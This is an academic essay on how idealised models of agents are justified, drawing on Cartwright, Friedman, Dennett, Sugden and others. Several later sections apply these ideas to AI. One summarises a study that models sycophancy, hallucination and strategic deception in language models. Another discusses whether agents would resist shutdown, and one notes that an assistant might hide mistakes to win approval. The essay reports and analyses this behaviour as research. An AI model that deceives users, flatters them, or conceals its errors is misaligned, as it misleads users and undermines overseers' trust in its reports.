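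The contributor who thought that agents with perfect predictors and known source code belong to a different world preferred to compare them to non-Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians reached by changing an axiom rather than by leaving something out of ordinary space. This contributor had worked on such problems, found them interesting for their own sake, and thought that studying them helps us understand real decisions. But McMullin and Cartwright would ask for more than a counterpart in another world. If real predictors do not have a lesser degree of the ideal predictor's ability, no correction term leads from the ideal case to the real one.

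The two comparisons may each fit a different assumption. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected her to take both. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a, and she treats her choice as evidence of what it predicted. Taking only the closed box then has an expected value of 1,000,000a dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000 dollars, so one box is better whenever a is greater than 0.5005. Perfect prediction, like zero friction, is one end of a scale, and she would make the same choice if the predictor were right only 51% of the time. Many decision theorists would tell her to take both boxes, because her choice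 cannot change what is already in them, but they would say so however accurate the predictor was.

An agent's knowledge of its own source code is harder to place on a scale. An agent that knows nine tenths of its code may have almost no idea what it will do, if the other tenth determines which parts run. Without a quantity that a modeller can move gradually away from the ideal value, the non-Euclidean comparison seems better.

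### When the result comes from the extra assumptions

In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, Cartwright (2009) says that she has long thought it unfair to criticise economics for making unrealistic assumptions, and compares economic models with Galilean experiments, which isolate a single cause. But she also raised one of the main objections to idealised models. As Knuuttila and Morgan summarise it, the models are over-constrained, meaning that economists construct the situation in the model to yield certain kinds of results.

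An experimenter who pumps the air out of a tube can watch what happens next, but a theorist has to derive it, and a stripped-down model may contain too little to derive anything from. So the theorist adds structure, such as a fixed number of generations or a particular formula for utility. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such additions "derivation facilitators". One that troubles her is the assumption that the values people put on a good vary continuously rather than in steps. It is hard to say which would be more realistic, because people may not form their valuations by drawing from a probability distribution at all.

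A small model of saving shows how much an addition like this can matter. Someone has 10 to spend this year and expects 10 next year. She cares equally about both years and can save or borrow any amount at zero interest. If next year's income is certain, she spends 10 in each year. Now suppose it will be either 5 or 15, with equal probability. If her utility from spending c in a year is log c, she saves 1.12. If it is c − c²/40, she saves nothing, and if it is c − c³/1,200, she borrows 0.625. All three formulas make her averse to risk, meaning she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. An economist who used only the logarithm might conclude that risk aversion leads people to save against uncertainty, when the result came from the choice of formula.

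The usual reply is robustness analysis, which means deriving a result again from several different sets of assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that a result which survives these changes is relatively free of the details of any one model. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, claim that economists are doing this when they refine their theoretical models. In the saving example, an economist who tried many formulas would find that uncertainty increases saving in those where the value of an extra unit of spending rises more and more steeply as spending falls, as it does with the logarithm. She could then test whether this previously hidden assumption is true of people.

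Cartwright's lecture includes a more successful case, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member independently has the same probability, greater than one half, of being right. Condorcet proved that the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, and that this probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

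Robert Goodin and Christian List later reviewed what happens when the assumptions change. The voters need not be equally good, as long as their average chance of being right is above one half. There can be more than two options, and the most popular one may still be the most likely to be correct even if each voter is right much less than half the time. With three options, for example, a large group will probably choose correctly if each voter has a 40% chance of picking the right option and a 30% chance of picking each wrong one. The votes can also depend on one another in certain ways. Cartwright thinks the lesson to export is Goodin and List's loose conclusion that democracy has "great epistemic merits", not the exact percentages.

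The word "certain" matters, however, because if every voter copies the first one, a group of any size is right exactly as often as that voter, and the tendency disappears. A robust result is only as secure as the range of assumptions people have tried. All three savers, for instance, maximise expected utility, and varying the formula would not reveal an error in that shared assumption.

### When the model does not come apart

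Rice goes further, arguing that robustness analysis depends on the same mistake as the models it is supposed to check. He identifies three assumptions behind the idea that a model's accurate parts are responsible for its success. First, the target system must be divisible, so that a scientist can separate the contributions of relevant factors from those of irrelevant ones. Second, the model must be divisible in the same way, into the contributions of its accurate and inaccurate parts. Third, the accurate parts must match the relevant factors, and the inaccurate parts must distort only the irrelevant ones. Someone who finds a result in many models, attributes it to their shared structure, and then looks for that structure in the world has made all three assumptions.

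The falling body satisfies these conditions unusually well. Its acceleration is the sum of two terms, g and −μv, and a physicist can remove the second without changing the first. Rice thinks few of the best scientific models are like this. In his view, most of them distort their targets throughout, including causes that make a large difference. Requiring accuracy only about the most important causes doesn't help, because many useful models get those wrong too. Scientists can still use such models, he says, because the distortions let them apply mathematical techniques that show how one quantity depends on another.

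In the example of the firm and the theorem, the problem appeared only when both assumptions were relaxed together. Rice's argument therefore does not rule out testing assumptions in groups, at least when the groups are small enough to try.

Luo and Chua agree that some assumptions are too entangled to remove one at a time, and they describe how physicists check models that depend on them. The earliest models of black holes came from exact solutions of Einstein's equations, which physicists could find only by assuming a great deal of symmetry, such as a perfectly spherical shape. The solutions contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. For a long time, many physicists suspected that the singularities were a product of the assumed symmetry. They could not test this by relaxing the symmetry gradually, because the equations are too hard to solve without it.

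Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead used different mathematics to prove that, under general conditions and without assuming symmetry, some paths through spacetime end and cannot be extended. Their conditions included the existence of a "trapped surface", from which not even light can move outwards. Demetrios Christodoulou later showed that such surfaces form from a wide range of starting conditions. Physicists came to trust one feature of the original model because it kept appearing in models without the doubtful assumptions, so nobody had to divide the original model into true and false parts.

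A comparable check on an agent model would be to derive the same behaviour without assuming rational choice, perhaps from how trial and error forms habits. The check would be much weaker if the second model shared the first model's idealisations. Luo and Chua also concede that a path that ends is not quite the same as infinite curvature, so the modeller has to judge whether two models really share a feature or are only described with the same word.

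### Why the way back is seldom a reversal

Knuuttila and Morgan object to the idea that scientists start from the full complexity of the world and simplify it. Many modellers start with something simple, perhaps a piece of mathematics borrowed from another field, and add to it. Because these modellers never took anything out, they have no list of things to put back. Knuuttila and Morgan describe four tasks that they face instead, using examples from economics.

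One task is to *recompose* the model by adding missing causes. The phrase "other things being equal" covers causes that the modeller treats as absent, considers too small to matter, or holds constant. Small causes may together have a large effect, and an absent cause may change how the others work once it is included. The modeller may also have to *reformulate* the mathematics, because a model can stop working without a simplification it depends on. For example, a well-known model of saving has just two generations, workers and retired people, and adding children would make it more realistic but harder to work with.

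The modeller also has to make abstract ideas *concrete*. Health economists turned "utility" into the quality-adjusted life year, which rates a year of life from 0 for death to 1 for full health. This made the idea usable in hospitals, but only by assuming that equal steps on the scale are equally valuable, which is doubtful near its ends. Finally, she has to *situate* the model in a particular place or subject. When economists applied the model of supply and demand to labour instead of goods, it led them to the concept of voluntary unemployment, the idea that people without jobs have chosen leisure. The model led to this concept whether or not any jobs were available to those people.

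Frank Knight's economic man of 1921 is the example that bears most directly on ideal agents. Knight gave him perfect knowledge and perfect foresight in order to study pure economic rationality. Reversing this idealisation takes more than making him uncertain again. Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from genuine uncertainty, to which they can't, and only risk fits easily into the mathematics. Knight later remarked that his ideal man was in effect a slot machine, with no intelligence and no power of reasoning, since someone who already knows everything has nothing to work out. Knuuttila and Morgan point out that supplying the intelligence needed to turn him back into a person is a considerable problem in artificial intelligence.

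Some idealisations about reasoners are easier to undo. Kuipers (2023), in *Conceptual Concretization*, applies Nowak's method to the way an ideal reasoner learns. Under Bayes' rule, someone who learns E for certain changes her probability for A to P(A|E), the probability of A given E. Richard Jeffrey's rule covers someone who becomes only partly confident of E. If her new probability for E is q, her new probability for A is qP(A|E) + (1 − q)P(A|not E). Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.8 if the clouds are dark and 0.2 if they are not. If she sees clearly that they are dark, her probability for rain becomes 0.8. If a glimpse leaves her 70% sure that they are dark, it becomes 0.62. Setting q to 1 gives back Bayes' rule, just as setting μ to zero gives back Galileo's law. Kuipers is refining a concept, which leaves open whether real people or machines learn this way.

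Luo and Chua reply to Knuuttila and Morgan that critics have themselves idealised de-idealisation by treating it as a full reversal, which was never possible because nobody has a complete description of the world. They read McMullin as asking for much less, since he wrote of "gradually adding back the complexities". To check a model, a physicist needs only a description that is more realistic in the respects that matter for her purpose, and she can keep using the simpler model afterwards. For example, a stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

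When no better model exists, physicists can compare a model's predictions with measurements over a long period and study the errors that remain. Newton's law of gravitation seemed to give only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. The error had a definite size and pattern, and it led Alexis Clairaut to carry the calculation a stage further, where he found the missing half without changing the law. Luo and Chua distinguish this method from merely fitting the data, because it depends on a record of which refinements reduce the errors and which do not. The Bohr model eventually failed by the same standard.

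Their least clear-cut example is the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and affect their neighbours. Physicists at first dismissed it as a mathematical curiosity. In the 1960s they compared it with measurements of gases near the critical point, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. For a quantity that describes how pressure varies with volume near that point, older theories gave a value of 3, the Ising model gave 5.2, and the data suggested about 4.2. This slight improvement would be weak evidence on its own, but later refinements to the model and the experiments brought the figures closer together, which counts in the model's favour.

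This answers the claim that idealised models go unchecked in physics. It is less clear how much of this answer applies to models of agents. One reason for caution, which Cartwright takes from Max Weber, is that physicists can choose concepts that suit exact treatment, while social scientists have to study what people care about, whether or not it can be measured precisely. Any observatory can measure the error in a prediction of the Moon's position, but an error in a model of someone's preferences is often hard even to identify.

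### What the view asks of an agent model

Anyone who defends an agent model in this way has to name the quality it isolates, and "rationality" is usually too broad. Cartwright complains that a modeller can always adjust the utilities, probabilities and available options after the event so that whatever someone did counts as maximising expected utility. Rationality in this sense fits every possible action, so a model of it isolates nothing. "Chooses an option more often when it brings more reward" is narrow enough, since an agent could fail to do it. Another participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that agent foundations should ask how stable goals are and how easily they can be redirected, and both questions also concern specific qualities.

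The defender then needs evidence that the target has the quality and keeps it outside the setting where people first observed it. Cartwright illustrates the danger of assuming this with a study of whether government spending raised living standards in Sri Lanka. The economists' equation used a single number for the effect of such spending in every developing country at every time, as if it were a constant of nature. Cartwright sees no good reason to think such a number exists. Similarly, an experimenter who finds that a language-model agent responds to rewards in one set of tasks has not yet shown that the agent has a capacity. She would need to vary the tasks, the wording and the competing instructions, and see whether rewards still push its choices in the same direction.

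Missing factors also do not always behave like drag. Amartya Sen held that people sometimes act from commitment, taking account of another person's goals without adopting them as their own. Philip Pettit, whom Cartwright quotes, says that sympathy adjusts the motor of self-interest, whereas commitment "puts another motor in its place". If Pettit is right, an economist can't correct a model of self-interested people by adding a term for commitment, because people acting from commitment are not driven by self-interest.

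Finally, the defender needs *a route back from the ideal case*. The best route is an equation with a term for whatever the model left out, such as μ for drag or q for partial confidence. Leike and Hutter's approximate version of AIXI is a step of this kind, although no real machine could run it in any practical time. Without an equation, the defender can look for the same behaviour in a model built on different assumptions, or record how the errors shrink as the model improves. If she has none of these, she may still hope that someone will find one, as the contributor who spoke of frictionless planes did. But Robert Batterman sees something paradoxical in justifying an idealisation on the grounds that it can be eliminated later. Until someone eliminates it, a conclusion about the ideal agent remains a hypothesis about the real one.

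## The view that explanatory power is justification enough

The Galilean defence of an ideal-agent model relies on someone later replacing the model's false assumptions. Other defenders think the assumptions can stay permanently if the model accounts well enough for what real systems do. By this, some mean that false assumptions do no harm if the model's predictions come true. Others mean that we can rightly treat a system as an agent whenever this gives a short and accurate description of its behaviour. Still others mean that a false assumption can itself help to explain behaviour, by marking a factor that makes no difference to it. People often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence. For example, a long record of correct predictions does not show which of a model's assumptions made no difference.

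### False assumptions and true predictions

Milton Friedman defended the claim about predictions in a 1953 essay on method in economics. He argued that an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the equations of motion, judged every angle exactly by eye and did the calculations in an instant. The player does none of this, but the hypothesis still predicts his shots well, because he would not be an expert unless he could get much the same results some other way. Friedman thought that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and chose whatever brought the highest expected return. A businessman may say that he simply charges his average cost, but Friedman did not regard this as evidence against the hypothesis, which is about what the firm does and not how its owner decides.

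Friedman thought there were limits to how false an assumption could be. He pointed out that the law of falling bodies in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same. Whether that pressure is "close enough" to zero depends on what is falling, how far, and how accurate the answer has to be. He counted a statement of where the formula works as part of the hypothesis. By that standard, an economist who says that firms maximise returns also has to say which firms do so, over what period, and how large an error she will accept.

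Friedman also gave a reason to expect the hypothesis that firms maximise their returns to succeed. He argued that a firm will prosper if its decisions come close to maximising its returns, whatever guides those decisions, and will otherwise lose money until it closes. This argument concerns the process that produces the behaviour, so his confidence did not rest on past predictions alone.

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, Hausman (2012) asks why Friedman's essay is still influential when methodologists have rarely praised it. His main objection compares a theory to a used car. A used car is good if it drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, and a test drive would be enough to judge this if it covered every journey the buyer will ever make. But she has driven the car for only twenty minutes on dry roads, so looking under the hood helps her judge how it will cope with a mountain pass in winter.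 It also helps her find the fault if the car breaks down.

The example of the billiard player shows what the inspection adds. If his club fits a new cloth with 44% more rolling resistance, a ball needs 20% more speed to roll the same distance, because that distance is proportional to the square of its speed. A player who really solved the equations, and knew the new resistance, would get the first shot right. One who relied on practice would hit the ball at the usual speed, and it would roll only 69% as far as he wanted. An observer could not tell which kind of player he was from his shots on the old cloth, however many she watched.

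Friedman could reply that the type of cloth on the billiard table is one of the circumstances the hypothesis has to specify, and that inspecting a mechanism matters only because it improves predictions. Hausman can accept both points, because his objection is about the evidence for predictions that nobody has checked yet. An observer who knows that the player learned by practice can expect him to have trouble with a new cloth before he takes a shot on it. The observer could not predict this from the player's record alone.

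### Agency as compression

One can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move. This is much quicker than tracing the currents in the computer or working through the code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the *intentional stance*. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it "really" has them.

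Dennett's claim goes further than Friedman's. Friedman accepted that the billiard player does no calculations but thought this did not matter. If Dennett is right, the chess program does have the goal ascribed to it, so a model that includes the goal need not be associational. A model in which the program is also logically omniscient is still associational, because the program sometimes misses the best move.

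Counting bits gives an exact measure of how short and accurate a description is. Suppose that an office robot moves in one of four directions at each step. A plain list of 1,000 moves takes 2,000 bits, at two bits per move. An observer instead describes the robot as taking the shortest route to the nearest can, or to its charger when its battery is low. If that description takes 200 bits and gives the right move 95% of the time, she needs about 366 more bits to correct the wrong moves, for a total of 566. For a record of only 100 moves, the description and its corrections would take about 237 bits, compared with 200 for the plain list. By this measure, the same robot is worth describing in terms of goals only when the record is long enough.

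Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, uses this approach to compare how six fields model agents. He treats memory, goals and similar features as parts of a model that researchers include when the gain in accuracy is worth the extra complexity. His first example is the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without a nervous system that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists can describe it with an equation for the density ρᵢ of protoplasm (the cell's living material) in each tube i:

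dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The α term moves the density towards a set level ρᵢ*, and the β term evens out differences between neighbouring tubes j. No term in the equation represents a plan or a memory of earlier mazes. Developmental biologists instead describe regions of the cell as competent sub-agents with their own goals, computer scientists describe the mould as a distributed search algorithm, and many cognitive scientists would say it is not an agent at all.

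Hallgren concludes that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, because each captures something useful for a different purpose. This is a good reason not to argue about which field has the true definition of "agent", but it does not settle cases where the descriptions make different predictions. In the control theorist's equation, the mould can only correct present errors, whereas the developmental biologist expects it to adapt to new disturbances in ways that simple feedback cannot explain. If an experimenter finds a disturbance for which the two descriptions predict different movements, at least one must be wrong, however well both compress the mould's behaviour in ordinary mazes.

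### Assumptions that mark what makes no difference

According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Many textbooks derive the law by assuming that gas molecules never collide, although each molecule in air does so billions of times a second. Michael Strevens argues that the assumption improves the explanation because it shows readers that collisions make no difference to the law, which a faithful description of every collision would obscure.

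Michael Weisberg calls a related practice *minimalist idealisation*. The modeller includes only the core causes of a phenomenon and, unlike a Galilean modeller, has no plan to add the others later. One of his examples is the Ising model of a magnet. Adding the details of a particular metal would make it harder to see why so many different materials behave alike.

Angela Potochnik goes further than Strevens. She thinks scientists often idealise factors that do make a difference, and are right to, because the same event is part of many causal patterns and a model may be meant to show only one. A biologist who wants to show how natural selection shaped an animal's foraging may ignore the genetics of the trait, even though genetics also affected the outcome. Potochnik thinks science aims at understanding, which people, because their minds are limited, may reach more easily through a false model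 than a true one.

Strevens's argument covers only conclusions about an ideal agent that still hold when the idealised factor takes its real values. It covers the claim about larger rewards, but not the claim that a firm never pays to have a theorem checked. Potochnik's argument requires less, so it supports weaker conclusions. An economist could use it to keep an omniscient firm in a model of how prices respond to demand, even if the cost of thinking also affects prices. The model might show one real pattern in pricing, but it would not show how much of an actual price change that pattern explains.

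### Reproducing, explaining and intervening

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* sorts computer scientists' models of social problems by whether they reproduce a phenomenon, explain it or suggest an intervention. The thesis, by Kavya Ravichandran, also models how "pessimism traps" form, in which people settle for less ambitious goals because of what others chose before them. It then designs subsidies that could move a community out of these traps permanently.

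A standard model of herding, with invented numbers, shows why the three uses need different kinds of evidence. People in a town choose in turn between a safe career worth 0.5 and an ambitious one worth 1 if it suits people from the town and 0 if not. At the start, the two possibilities are equally likely. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier people chose, and follows her own hint if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two people have discouraging hints, they choose the safe career. A third person with an encouraging hint then puts the chance that the ambitious career is suitable at only 30%, so she also chooses the safe one. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so their choices never reveal their encouraging hints.

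This herding model reproduces a town in which nobody is ambitious, but so do a model in which people copy their neighbours without thinking and one in which they dislike risk. The models make different predictions about a subsidy of 0.25 for the ambitious career. In the herding model, the third person would now accept if her hint was encouraging (0.3 + 0.25 is more than 0.5) and refuse if it was discouraging, since she would then put the chance at about 7%. Her choice would therefore reveal her hint to everyone after her. People who copy without thinking would ignore the money. A council that had seen only the existing pattern would have no grounds for expecting the subsidy to work.

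The thesis's model of grit raises a similar question because it represents grit in two ways, as optimism and as tolerance of discomfort. Either could explain why a student stays on a hard course, but accurate information about how the course usually turns out might change an optimist's mind and not a tolerant student's. The thesis also judges choices by their competitive ratio, which compares what a chooser gets with what she could have got if she had known all the payoffs in advance. This makes omniscience a benchmark for the student without having to assume that she has it.

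### A utility function for every behaviour

An explanation has to rule something out. The bare claim that an agent maximises utility rules out no behaviour, because every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. To see this, take any policy π, which assigns an action to every possible history of observations and actions. Define a utility function u over complete histories so that u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π always gets utility 1, the highest available, and one that might depart from π has a lower expected utility.

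In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to challenge the claim that arguments for coherent preferences are enough to show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories of exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. Nobody would infer from this that the robot will gather resources or resist being switched off. Those conclusions require a further assumption about what the utility function depends on.

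A small example shows how such an addition lets the hypothesis rule out some behaviour again. A robot picks one fruit from each of four menus: apple or banana, banana or cherry, apple or cherry, and all three together. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. If its utility can depend on the whole history, including which menu it faced, every pattern maximises some utility function, so the hypothesis that the robot maximises utility rules out none. If utility depends only on the fruit it gets, with no ties, there are six ways to rank the fruits and each produces a different pattern, so the hypothesis rules out the other 18. If the robot also prefers fruit with more sugar, and the three differ in sugar content, only one pattern is left.

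Each restriction adds a claim that could be false of the robot. The robot might choose an apple over a banana but switch to the banana when a cherry is on offer. Without the restrictions, a modeller could explain the switch afterwards by giving "an apple when there is a cherry" a lower utility. *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about economics. It calls expected utility maximisation a conceptual framework that can be refuted only once someone specifies the states, acts and outcomes, and what the utility function may depend on.

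Karl Popper's philosophy of social science has a similar difficulty. He proposed explaining people's actions by describing their situation and adding the principle that people act appropriately to it. Popper required scientific laws to be falsifiable, but as the economist D. Wade Hands observes, it is not clear that anything could falsify this principle.

Dennett has an answer to the construction, because he requires a description to be short as well as accurate. Writing down the utility function that rewards π requires writing down π itself, so the description is at least as long as a list of what the system does in every situation. By contrast, "wants the fruit with the most sugar" is much shorter than a list of choices from a thousand menus. Even so, several short descriptions may fit the same choices, which limits what we can infer about goals from behaviour.

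### What economists' models are for

Gilboa and colleagues, themselves economic theorists, aim to report why economists value models that predict badly. They compare an economic model to an architect's scale model of a town square, which the architect may use to show an existing square, propose a new one or test whether certain buildings would fit. Economists may similarly test whether behaviour that seems to conflict with rational choice is compatible with it, by building a model in which rational agents would behave that way. Gilboa and colleagues call such models "analytical".

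Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues had previously suggested two other uses for models. In *Economic Models as Analogies* (2011), they hold that some models are "theoretical cases", which economists compare with a new situation as they would a past event. A counterexample refutes a general rule but not a case. In *Economics* (2018), they add that a model can expose a mistake in someone's reasoning. If a government estimates the revenue from a new tax by multiplying the rate by current sales, an economist can object that people will buy less, even if she cannot say how much less.

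Under the 2018 paper's definition, a theory predicts an outcome only if every plausible model of the situation leads to it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Even a tiny offer should succeed if the players care only about money, but it may fail if they also care about pride or fairness. Game theory alone therefore does not predict the offer, but it can show that a confident forecast of tiny offers depends on assuming that only money matters.

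Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, accepts some of these uses and rejects others. He defends exploring concepts, even when this has no direct link to observation. In 1987, for example, Robert Aumann built a consistent mathematical model of players who are all rational, all know this about one another, all know that they know it, and so on. Game theorists routinely assume such players, so they have good reason to find out whether the assumption makes sense.

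Sugden objects to theorists who look for any assumptions, however implausible, that will reconcile an awkward observation with the standard framework. His example is that people tend to demand more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it. Defenders of the standard theory suggested that people misreported their values in surveys, or that the gap arose because owning the good makes a person richer. Experimenters then used real payments and controlled for the effect of wealth, and the gap remained. Sugden imagines a theorist who responds that he always knew his explanation was implausible, and that he will now look for another implausible one to fit the new results. If that is all the theorist offers, Sugden thinks experimenters have no reason to test it.

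Defenders of analytical models can reply with Gilboa and colleagues' argument that understanding is most useful in unfamiliar situations. Suppose an economist finds that utility maximisation fits people's choices of groceries and wonders whether it will also fit their choices of career. If she knows that utility maximisation amounts to having complete and transitive preferences, she can ask whether preferences over careers are likely to be transitive. That question is useful, but knowing the equivalence gives her no evidence about the answer. *Insider apology for microeconomic theorising?* (Janssen, Knuuttila and Morgan, 2024) also denies that maximisation and equilibrium still unify economics.

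Sugden's example of good modelling is Thomas Schelling's work on segregation. Schelling placed dimes and pennies on a checkerboard and moved a coin if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board soon divided into separate areas, although the rule moved coins only when they were in a small minority. Sugden compares the model to a realistic novel, which describes a world that does not exist but could. Some philosophers think Schelling showed only a possible cause of segregation. Sugden replies that even on this reading, Schelling was inviting people to consider that the explanation may be true and to find out whether it is.

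### Rational behaviour under a wrong world model

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use an idealised agent to explain three persistent faults in language models: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination (confidently making things up) and strategic deception. They argue that all three are rational for an agent with a mistaken picture of the world that its own experience does not correct. They take the theory, called Berk-Nash rationalizability, from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo.

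The agent does not know the true process Q that determines the consequences of its actions. It can represent only certain world models Q_θ, and none of them matches Q. If it takes each action a with frequency π(a), it comes to believe whichever models minimise

Σₐ π(a) D(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a model fits the data. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility according to those models. An action is an equilibrium if taking it produces data that lead to beliefs under which it is the best action. To find everything that the agent might keep doing, including behaviour that never settles down, one starts with all its actions, strikes out those that no belief learned from the remaining actions could justify, and repeats. Xu and colleagues would call a system safe only if every action left at the end is safe.

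A simple example with invented numbers illustrates this. An assistant that seeks approval can either agree with a mistaken user or correct him. It assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ, so a higher rate for one means a lower rate for the other. In fact, the two rates are independent. The table compares this assistant with one that knows both true rates.

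| True approval when it agrees | True approval when it corrects | Assistant that knows both rates | Assistant with the wrong world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 70% | 90% | Corrects | Keeps doing whichever it did at first |
| 40% | 30% | Agrees | Keeps switching, and agrees about two thirds of the time |

In the 70%/90% case, an assistant that starts by agreeing sees 70% approval, concludes that only 30% of users would approve of a correction, and keeps agreeing. Raising the approval for corrections to 100% would not help, because the assistant never makes any. In the 40%/30% case, whichever option the assistant chooses, the other then looks better, so it keeps switching.

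Xu and colleagues derive the same kinds of outcome for sycophancy and hallucination, which become either stable or cyclical depending on the rewards. In their model of strategic deception, the agent misjudges the risk and may keep deceiving no matter how severe the real penalty is. They also tested six language models (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano) and mapped which behaviour appeared under which rewards. They report that the maps matched the theory, with safe behaviour confined to narrow regions. They conclude that their results "definitively" rule out standard equilibrium models, in which agents have correct world models.

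Some of the experimental results rule out more than others. Xu and colleagues emphasise that safety changes abruptly as rewards change. But an assistant that knows both approval rates also changes abruptly, where one rate overtakes the other, so a sharp boundary alone does not count against it. Persistent sycophancy when correction would earn more counts against an assistant that knows the true rates, but not against one that has learned a habit of agreeing, or one with a sound world model that has never tried correcting anyone. Endless switching is harder to explain with these alternatives, and so is a boundary exactly where the wrong world model implies it should be.

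The theory also has a version of the triviality construction. If a modeller can choose the agent's world models freely, they can give it only one, in which a certain action has excellent consequences and every other action has terrible ones. No data can change the agent's mind, because it has no other model to adopt, and the action is an equilibrium. Almost any behaviour is therefore rational under some wrong world model. The explanation of sycophancy is informative because it makes a more specific claim, that language models treat approval as if it were accuracy, but the mathematics does not show that they do. Xu and colleagues call the three faults "structural necessities", but they are necessary only for an agent with the assumed world model.

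Their proposed remedy, "Subjective Model Engineering", could provide a better test. It means shaping what an agent can believe instead of adjusting its rewards. If researchers got a language model to distinguish approval from accuracy, and its sycophancy then disappeared under rewards that had previously sustained it, the explanation would have passed a test it could easily have failed, because a habit of agreeing would probably survive the change.

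### Common successes and rare failures

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends Dennett's account of agency and holds that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. Shah mostly agreed, but objected that this account cannot support arguments about catastrophic risk from AI. Those arguments rely on the prediction that a system will do something new after deployment. The intentional stance may have given good predictions in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction, so he asked why anyone should expect the predictions to remain reliable in one that does. He thought the answer would have to come from elsewhere, such as the details of how the system works, trends in measured behaviour, or the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

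jbkjr replied that one could require a model of a system's beliefs and goals to keep working in new situations, and that such a model would probably have to mirror the real causes of the behaviour. Shah accepted this. Their agreement supports Hausman, because it means that someone who wants to rely on the intentional stance in a new situation has to look under the hood first.

A good record of predictions may prove little. Suppose that a model of an AI agent has predicted its behaviour correctly 1,000 times, and that the situation that worries us comes up once in 10,000 uses. There is a 90% chance that the record does not include that situation, in which case it would look the same whether the model was always right there or always wrong. Even for ordinary use, 1,000 correct predictions without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a failure rate as high as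 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. That estimate also assumes that future uses resemble past ones, which is in doubt when a system gets new abilities or new tasks.

More data of the same kind will not help an observer choose between two models that make the same predictions about it. An assistant that wants to help its users and one that wants their approval may behave identically as long as users can tell good work from bad. If both models give the observed behaviour the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, however many tasks are recorded. The models predict different behaviour when the assistant can win approval by hiding a mistake. An observer who has never seen it in that position has to rely on what she knows about how developers trained it or how it works inside.

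An associational construct can still be justified by what it explains. The model of the office robot, for example, rules out a robot that ignores its battery. An engineer can test the model by changing the robot's starting position, the number of cans and the distance to the charger. If the robot still goes home when the model predicts, she is justified in treating it as if it calculated expected rewards, and she can use the model for similar offices. But the model doesn't include stairs, so if someone puts a can at the top of a staircase, it gives her no reason to think that the robot will stop at the edge.

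## The view that the ideal agent is a standard which capable systems approach

If a system behaves differently from a model, that normally counts against the model. Some defenders of ideal-agent models reply that the system falls short of how it ought to behave, or that it is not yet capable enough for the model to fit. The first reply relies on the *normative thesis*, that the model states how an agent ought to reason and choose, and the second on the *convergence thesis*, that systems come to resemble the model as they become more capable. The normative thesis can be true even if the convergence thesis is false. For example, drivers ought to keep to the speed limit, but more skilful drivers don't necessarily keep to it more closely.

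### The ideal as a norm

Roussos (2021) argues in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* that philosophers who study rational belief with mathematics build models much as scientists do. On his account, a model is normative if someone uses it to evaluate agents, guide their actions or explore possible norms. A model's role can therefore change while its content stays the same. An architect's plan at first describes a building that doesn't exist, but once construction starts, builders follow the plan and inspectors judge their work by it. Expected utility theory changes roles in the same way when economists take it over from philosophers.

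Modellers usually defend a false assumption by arguing, for example, that the error is negligible. Roussos adds another defence, that real agents ought to be as the model describes them. Many philosophers assume transitive preferences for this reason. An economist who wants to predict behaviour can't use this defence, because people don't necessarily obey norms. Roussos thinks the economist should instead say that people's preferences are approximately transitive, perhaps because people accept the norm.

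Some features of the ideal agent are not norms. Bayesian models, which represent beliefs as probabilities, usually make the agent logically omniscient, so it would have been certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone proved it. Roussos thinks it is plainly wrong to call mathematicians irrational for having been unsure. He therefore says that a normative model needs a "key", like the key to a map, so that users know which of the model's features apply to real agents.

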